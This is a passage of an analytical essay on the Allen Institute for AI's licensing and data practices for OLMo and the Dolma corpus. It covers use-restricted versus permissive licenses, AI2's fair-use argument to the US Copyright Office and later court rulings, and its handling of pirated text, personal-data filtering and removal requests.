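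*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) considers who can sue when someone breaks a model's license. In its example, BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a stranger online. The right to sue the harasser for breaking the license might belong to the victim, to BigScience, or only to the company that improved the model. If that company does nothing, BigScience might have to sue it for failing to act.

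Courts have a possible answer in the third-party beneficiary, someone outside a contract whom the parties intended to benefit and who can therefore enforce it. When the essay appeared, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open source projects, was relying on this idea in a lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. It had bought Vizio's televisions and was demanding source code that the software's license required Vizio to share. But it is easier to identify a buyer who didn't get the promised code than everyone whom a misused model might harm.

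AI2 would have faced similar uncertainty with Dolma under ImpACT. If a lab had shared a filtered copy and a recipient had used it for surveillance, the recipient's agreement would have been with the lab, and AI2 might have needed the lab's help to enforce it.

### Restrictions and permissive terms since 2024

McDuff and colleagues, who favor use restrictions, acknowledge in their 2025 paper that there is little anyone can do to check that people obey them. Existing software can scan a project and detect code under a particular license, but it can't easily tell what someone is doing with that code, which is what a use restriction is about. The researchers suggest watermarks in a model's output, ways of identifying copied models, and a public channel for complaints. They also note that courts have not tested use restrictions.

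Their new count covered 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. About 12% of the licensed models had use restrictions, compared with 24% under RAIL in the 2024 study. The number of restricted models still rose, to nearly 80,000, because the total grew so quickly. The categories may not match exactly, but the 2025 definition appears broader, so the fall in share is probably real. Over 61% had open source licenses.

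The researchers also ran a website where people could build a custom license from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People made 308 licenses there in 14 months, which suggests some demand for the kind of adaptation Dumas had hoped for. Several of AI2's more unusual choices were optional on the site, and few people picked them. A ban on military surveillance appeared in 16% of the licenses, and a required label on machine-written text in 18%. Even the most popular optional clause appeared in only 25%, so most users seem to have been content with the standard list.

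Other developers have also changed their approach to licensing, though not always toward permissive licenses as AI2 did. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT license. Stable Diffusion went from a restricted license to an open source one and back.

AI2 has kept permissive licenses for its main models. In November 2025 it released Olmo 3, trained on Dolma 3, a new corpus of about six trillion tokens. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* reported that all the Olmo 3 models are under Apache 2.0, and the European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists the same license for the updated Olmo 3.1. In May 2026 AI2 said it had also released nine datasets for Molmo 2, its model for images and video, under a permissive license.

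AI2 still states how it intends its models to be used. On the Hugging Face page for *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, it gives the license as Apache 2.0 and then describes the model as "intended for research and educational use". Apache 2.0 also allows commercial use, so a company that builds a product on the model may be departing from AI2's intentions without breaking the license.

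## Copyright, personal data and removal requests in open training data

Dumas co-signed AI2's letter of October 30, 2023, which responded to the US Copyright Office's request for public comments on AI and copyright. In it, AI2 gave its legal justification for using other people's text. AI2 could answer in more detail than most developers because it had already published its training corpus.

### The argument for fair use

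The signatories concede that "much or most" of AI2's training data is copyrighted, because copyright attaches automatically to any original work once someone writes it down. They rule out asking for permission because the corpus had over five billion documents, and nobody could identify all the authors, let alone get an answer from each one.

The signatories call the alternative, training only on text that needs no permission, "untenable". They cite a count of 228 billion tokens of "non-copyrighted" text, less than a tenth of Dolma's 3,084 billion, and expect a model trained on so little text to be less capable and possibly more biased.

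The label "non-copyrighted" is wrong. According to the license column in the letter's table, only about 31 billion of those tokens are in the public domain, mostly legal texts. The other 197 billion come from copyrighted works with open licenses, such as Wikipedia articles and open source code, and those licenses set conditions such as crediting the author.

With the label corrected, text free of copyright is even scarcer than the signatories said. But developers can also use copyrighted text whose owners have given permission in advance, an option the signatories passed over. The 228 billion tokens were only what one group of researchers had identified by August 2023. Developers have since gathered far more openly licensed text and trained seven-billion-weight models on it that perform about as well as the early Llama models of that size. "Untenable" was therefore probably too strong a word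 for a model like the first OLMo.

The signatories therefore rely on fair use. Their main precedents are two lawsuits by the Authors Guild, against the HathiTrust digital library and against Google, over scanning millions of books without permission so that people could search them. A federal appeals court found both projects fair. The signatories apply the four statutory factors to training as follows:

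- **Purpose of the use.** A search index serves a different purpose from reading a book, and so does training a model. Lawyers call such a use "transformative".
- **Nature of the work.** Creative works usually get more protection than factual ones, but this matters little if the use is transformative.
- **Amount copied.** Developers copy whole works because they have to, and the public sees almost none of the text.
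- **Effect on the market.** Nobody reads a training dataset instead of buying the book.

Normally a defendant has to prove fair use. The signatories wanted the Office or Congress to affirm that training is "presumptively" fair, so that copyright owners would have to show why a particular case was not fair use.

The analogy with search is the weakest part of the argument. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, points out that Google Search would work just as well if a website contained random words, whereas a language model needs coherent, well-written text. The signatories come close to admitting this when they argue that leaving out copyrighted work would make the model worse. They could reply that a model learns facts and grammar, which nobody owns. That is partly true, but what a model learns about language is hard to separate from how particular people wrote.

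Atkinson had signed the letter himself as an AI2 lawyer. He left in January 2025 and now thinks courts should treat nearly all use of copyrighted works by generative AI companies as infringement. Either he changed his mind or he had signed an institutional position he didn't fully share. The letter therefore may not reflect Dumas's private views.

The Dolma paper, which also lists Dumas as an author, is more cautious than the letter. Soldaini and colleagues call the law "largely undetermined" and write only that training might be fair use. They cite the letter on the limits of existing doctrine.

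### A separate test for outputs

The signatories thought the four factors, written with print and radio in mind, were a poor fit for what models produce. They proposed extra questions about the developer's conduct: whether the people who collected the data honored opt-outs and removed duplicates so that the model would memorize less, whether the model was mainly for research, and whether users get a warning that its output may infringe.

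AI2 does well on some of these, since it is a nonprofit research institute and it removed duplicate pages and paragraphs from Dolma's web text. But within six months of the letter it dropped Dolma's responsible AI license, which would also have counted in its favor.

AI2's record on opt-outs is harder to judge. AI2 downloaded its web text in March 2023, from crawls that ran between 2020 and early 2023. The letter praises OpenAI and Google for letting websites refuse AI training, but Google didn't announce its opt-out until September 2023, after Dolma's release. Site owners could already block Common Crawl, the nonprofit whose crawls AI2 used, but in 2020 few had any reason to see that as a decision about AI.

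### What courts and the Copyright Office have since decided

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, the Copyright Office did not adopt the presumption and concluded that some training will be fair use and some will not. It rejected the idea that training is inherently "non-expressive", the signatories' term for copying that doesn't exploit an author's expression. But it thought noncommercial research was likely to be fair if the outputs don't reproduce the works. It also gave some weight to safeguards against outputs that reproduce them, which is close to the signatories' second proposal.

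Two federal judges in California ruled on copyright cases about language models the next month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not produced enough evidence that their market was harmed. He added that such training would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals.

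Chhabria's reasoning exposes a gap in the letter's analysis of the market factor. The signatories argue that a training dataset doesn't replace a book, but they leave outputs to their second proposal and so don't address the novelist's bigger worry, that the finished model will write cheap competing novels.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence. The company had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, the service it hoped to compete with. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) explains that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. The ruling therefore doesn't decide the legal position of a model like OLMo, but it counts against a presumption that covers AI training in general.

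The signatories' conclusion about training has held up fairly well in the two cases closest to theirs, but the blanket presumption has not. AI2 is also in a better position than Anthropic or Meta because it is a nonprofit, at least for the training itself.

### Does the argument cover publishing the corpus?

The signatories' fair-use recommendation mostly doesn't cover publishing training data. They limit it to training materials "used pre-release", and they stress that training communicates none of the original work to the public. AI2 had put its training dataset, Dolma, online about ten weeks earlier for anyone who filled in a form.

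The precedents don't help much here either, because AI2 gives away the copies. Google showed its users short snippets and kept the scans. Alsup allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought partly because it did not pass the scans on to anyone.

The signatories also argue that processing makes training data unsuitable for people to read, because developers may strip the layout, split long documents or change the reading order. Dolma's documents have lost their formatting but are still plain text, so someone who opens a file can read a news article from beginning to end. One of the letter's proposed questions is whether a dataset is in a format that only software can read, and for Dolma the answer would be no.

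AI2 has arguments for publishing the corpus. The fair use statute lists research as an example of a legitimate purpose, and researchers can't study how training text affects a model without the text. The harm to any one author is probably small, because few people would search 11 terabytes of files for an article that is, or was, on the open web. Soldaini and colleagues also told users not to treat the corpus as a replacement for its sources in its first datasheet, a standard form describing a dataset's contents and origins.

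Atkinson answers that AI2 doesn't limit the corpus to research. A company can wait for a nonprofit to collect data under a research justification, then download it for a commercial product. He would protect open releases only if a nonprofit makes them mainly for research, forbids commercial use, requires users to share their own versions on the same terms, and gives access only to verified researchers at nonprofit institutions. Dolma didn't meet those conditions under the ImpACT license, and the move to ODC-BY took it further from them.

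Atkinson's objection to AI2's choice of license is good, but his broader argument is less convincing. He reasons that if training is fair use, anyone who downloads and reads a book without paying must have an equally good defense, which would be absurd. Alsup's ruling avoids that result by judging how a company got its books separately from how it used them.

Publishers have made a similar complaint about Common Crawl. Search Engine Land reports that lawyers for Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, accused Common Crawl of infringing copyright by creating and distributing datasets of protected content. They argued that copyright is not an opt-out system, so owners shouldn't have to ask for removal. AI2 distributes much of the same kind of material and could face the same claim.

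AI2 hasn't faced a prominent lawsuit, which is a little surprising because, as Atkinson notes, copying should be easier to prove against a developer who publishes the data. He counted over forty suits against generative AI companies by mid-2025, and Meta was the only defendant that called its models open source. This may be partly because a small nonprofit like AI2 has far less money to pay in damages.

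### Which sources AI2 used

Leaving out Books3, a collection of pirated books, didn't keep all pirated text out of Dolma. Atkinson writes that The Washington Post and AI2 researchers found material from at least 28 known pirate sites in C4, a set of web pages that AI2 included in Dolma. AI2 ran C4 through its own filters, but Soldaini and colleagues describe no filter for pirated text.

AI2 defends its sources by saying that all of them were publicly available and that other developers were already training on them. It also says no current tool can reliably detect copyrighted material in a corpus of this size. Some open source developers complain that AI2 never checked the licenses of the pages in C4, but by AI2's account it couldn't have. Because the sources were already public and in use, AI2 didn't expect to add much harm, but a page being online doesn't mean its author has given up any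 rights.

The openly licensed parts of the data also raise an attribution problem. Dolma's code comes from projects with permissive licenses, which usually require people to keep the copyright notice. AI2 removed copyright statements from the top of code files because they are repetitive and make poor training text. It kept each file's license and origin in the metadata, so users of the dataset can still give credit. Code generated by a model trained on this data generally can't be credited in the same way, because nobody can trace a line back to every programmer whose work the model learned from.

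AI2 added Reddit posts after the first release, using the Pushshift archive, which it had downloaded by May 2023. Pushshift then stopped distributing the archive because Reddit changed its terms. AI2 discarded posts that users had deleted by the time of the archive but did not contact the people who wrote the rest.

### How AI2 filtered personal data

AI2 used regular expressions, which are patterns of characters, to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). The email pattern matches an @ sign with text on both sides. More sophisticated software can use context to recognize a name, but Soldaini and colleagues considered it too slow for a corpus this large.

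If a web page contained five or fewer matches, AI2 replaced each one with a marker giving the type of information removed, which affected 0.02% of documents. If there were six or more, AI2 deleted the whole page, reasoning that a page full of phone numbers probably contains other private details. This affected another 0.001%. The datasheet in the same paper gives 0.05% for masking and 0.11% for removal, as the August 2023 version did. The two removal figures differ by a factor of about 100, so neither is a reliable guide to how much personal data AI2 removed.

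The patterns miss a lot of personal data. The phone pattern matches only ten-digit numbers grouped in the North American way, so it would miss most numbers from other countries. The patterns would also miss an email address written as "jane at example dot com". AI2 didn't look for names, home addresses, bank details or medical histories. Atkinson cites a study by researchers from AI2 and Hugging Face that tested filters on eight common types of personal data and found the filters could reliably identify only the three types AI2 chose.

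AI2 applied the patterns to web pages, Reddit posts and code. It also scanned the code for passwords and access keys, and deleted any file with a match. It used its collection of academic papers largely unchanged, so the papers may still contain their authors' contact details.

Masking also doesn't hide personal information from someone who is looking for a particular person. Dolma identifies each web page by its URL so that researchers can trace where the text came from. Soldaini and colleagues explain that someone can use this to recover the original page, including whatever AI2 masked, from Common Crawl. Masking still stops a model from learning the email address from that page, and it stops people from harvesting email addresses directly from Dolma.

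AI2's experiments suggest it could have filtered more without making its models worse. It trained small models on data with different treatments of personal information and found no difference in performance, as expected when so few documents change. The main obstacles to more filtering were computing time and the lack of accurate tools.

### What happens to a removal request

AI2 didn't ask for consent from the people whose information might be in Dolma. It offers a form for those who want their information removed.

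Suppose a nurse wrote a blog post about her illness under her real name and finds it in Dolma. The filter would have masked her email address but left her name and diagnosis. She fills in the form and gives the page's URL, which AI2 can match to the document. AI2 can then delete the post, but it would have to do so in every version of Dolma it still offers.

She also owns the copyright in her post, so she could use the procedure in Ai2's *DMCA Policy*, which follows the US law on notices of online infringement. She would have to sign a notice identifying the post and the location of the copy, and state under penalty of perjury that she is entitled to act for the copyright owner. She could not use this procedure if somebody else had written about her illness, because she would not own the copyright.

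Removing the post might not shield AI2 from a lawsuit, because the law protects websites mainly from liability for material their users upload, and AI2 uploaded Dolma itself.

Privacy law may not give much help to someone who wants her data removed. Under Ai2's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, people must send deletion requests to the legal department and prove their identity, and their rights depend on where they live. Atkinson notes that California's privacy law doesn't apply to nonprofits like Ai2, and that European law has exceptions for scientific research. Ai2's form may therefore offer her more than the law requires.

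The notice is also hard to apply to Dolma. It allows Ai2 to put personal data in public research datasets if it has an agreement with the person or their consent, and Ai2 had neither for the people whose data is in Dolma. The lawyers were most likely thinking of people who use Ai2's websites and services. But the notice also covers information from publicly available sources, and it doesn't mention text that Ai2 collects from the web for training. Dumas had probably left before Ai2 published this version, so it isn't evidence of her views.

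If AI2 agrees to the nurse's request and promptly deletes the post, people who download Dolma afterward won't get it, and AI2 can leave it out of future training. But AI2 can't delete it from copies that people already have and may pass on. When AI2 still registered users, it could at least have asked them to delete the post.

Removing the post from the models is harder. OLMo's weights don't contain it as a file that someone could find and erase, and researchers have no dependable way to remove one person's details from a trained model. AI2 could train a new model without the post, at considerable expense, but people could keep using the old one. In practice, the nurse has to hope that the model never memorized her post. That is fairly likely if the post appeared only once among billions of documents.

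The Dolma paper overstates the protection for people whose data may be in the dataset. In the datasheet, Soldaini and colleagues say that AI2 restricts who can access the data and that its license limits what users may do with it. Both were true under the ImpACT license. But the same paper announces Dolma's release under ODC-BY, which has no such limits, so the datasheet answers are probably left over from an earlier draft.

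Keeping text out of a dataset is easier than removing it later. Ai2 now has its own web crawler, and the institute's *Crawling notice* gives the name that website owners can use to block it. Owners would also need to block Common Crawl, and neither step affects pages that the crawlers have already copied.
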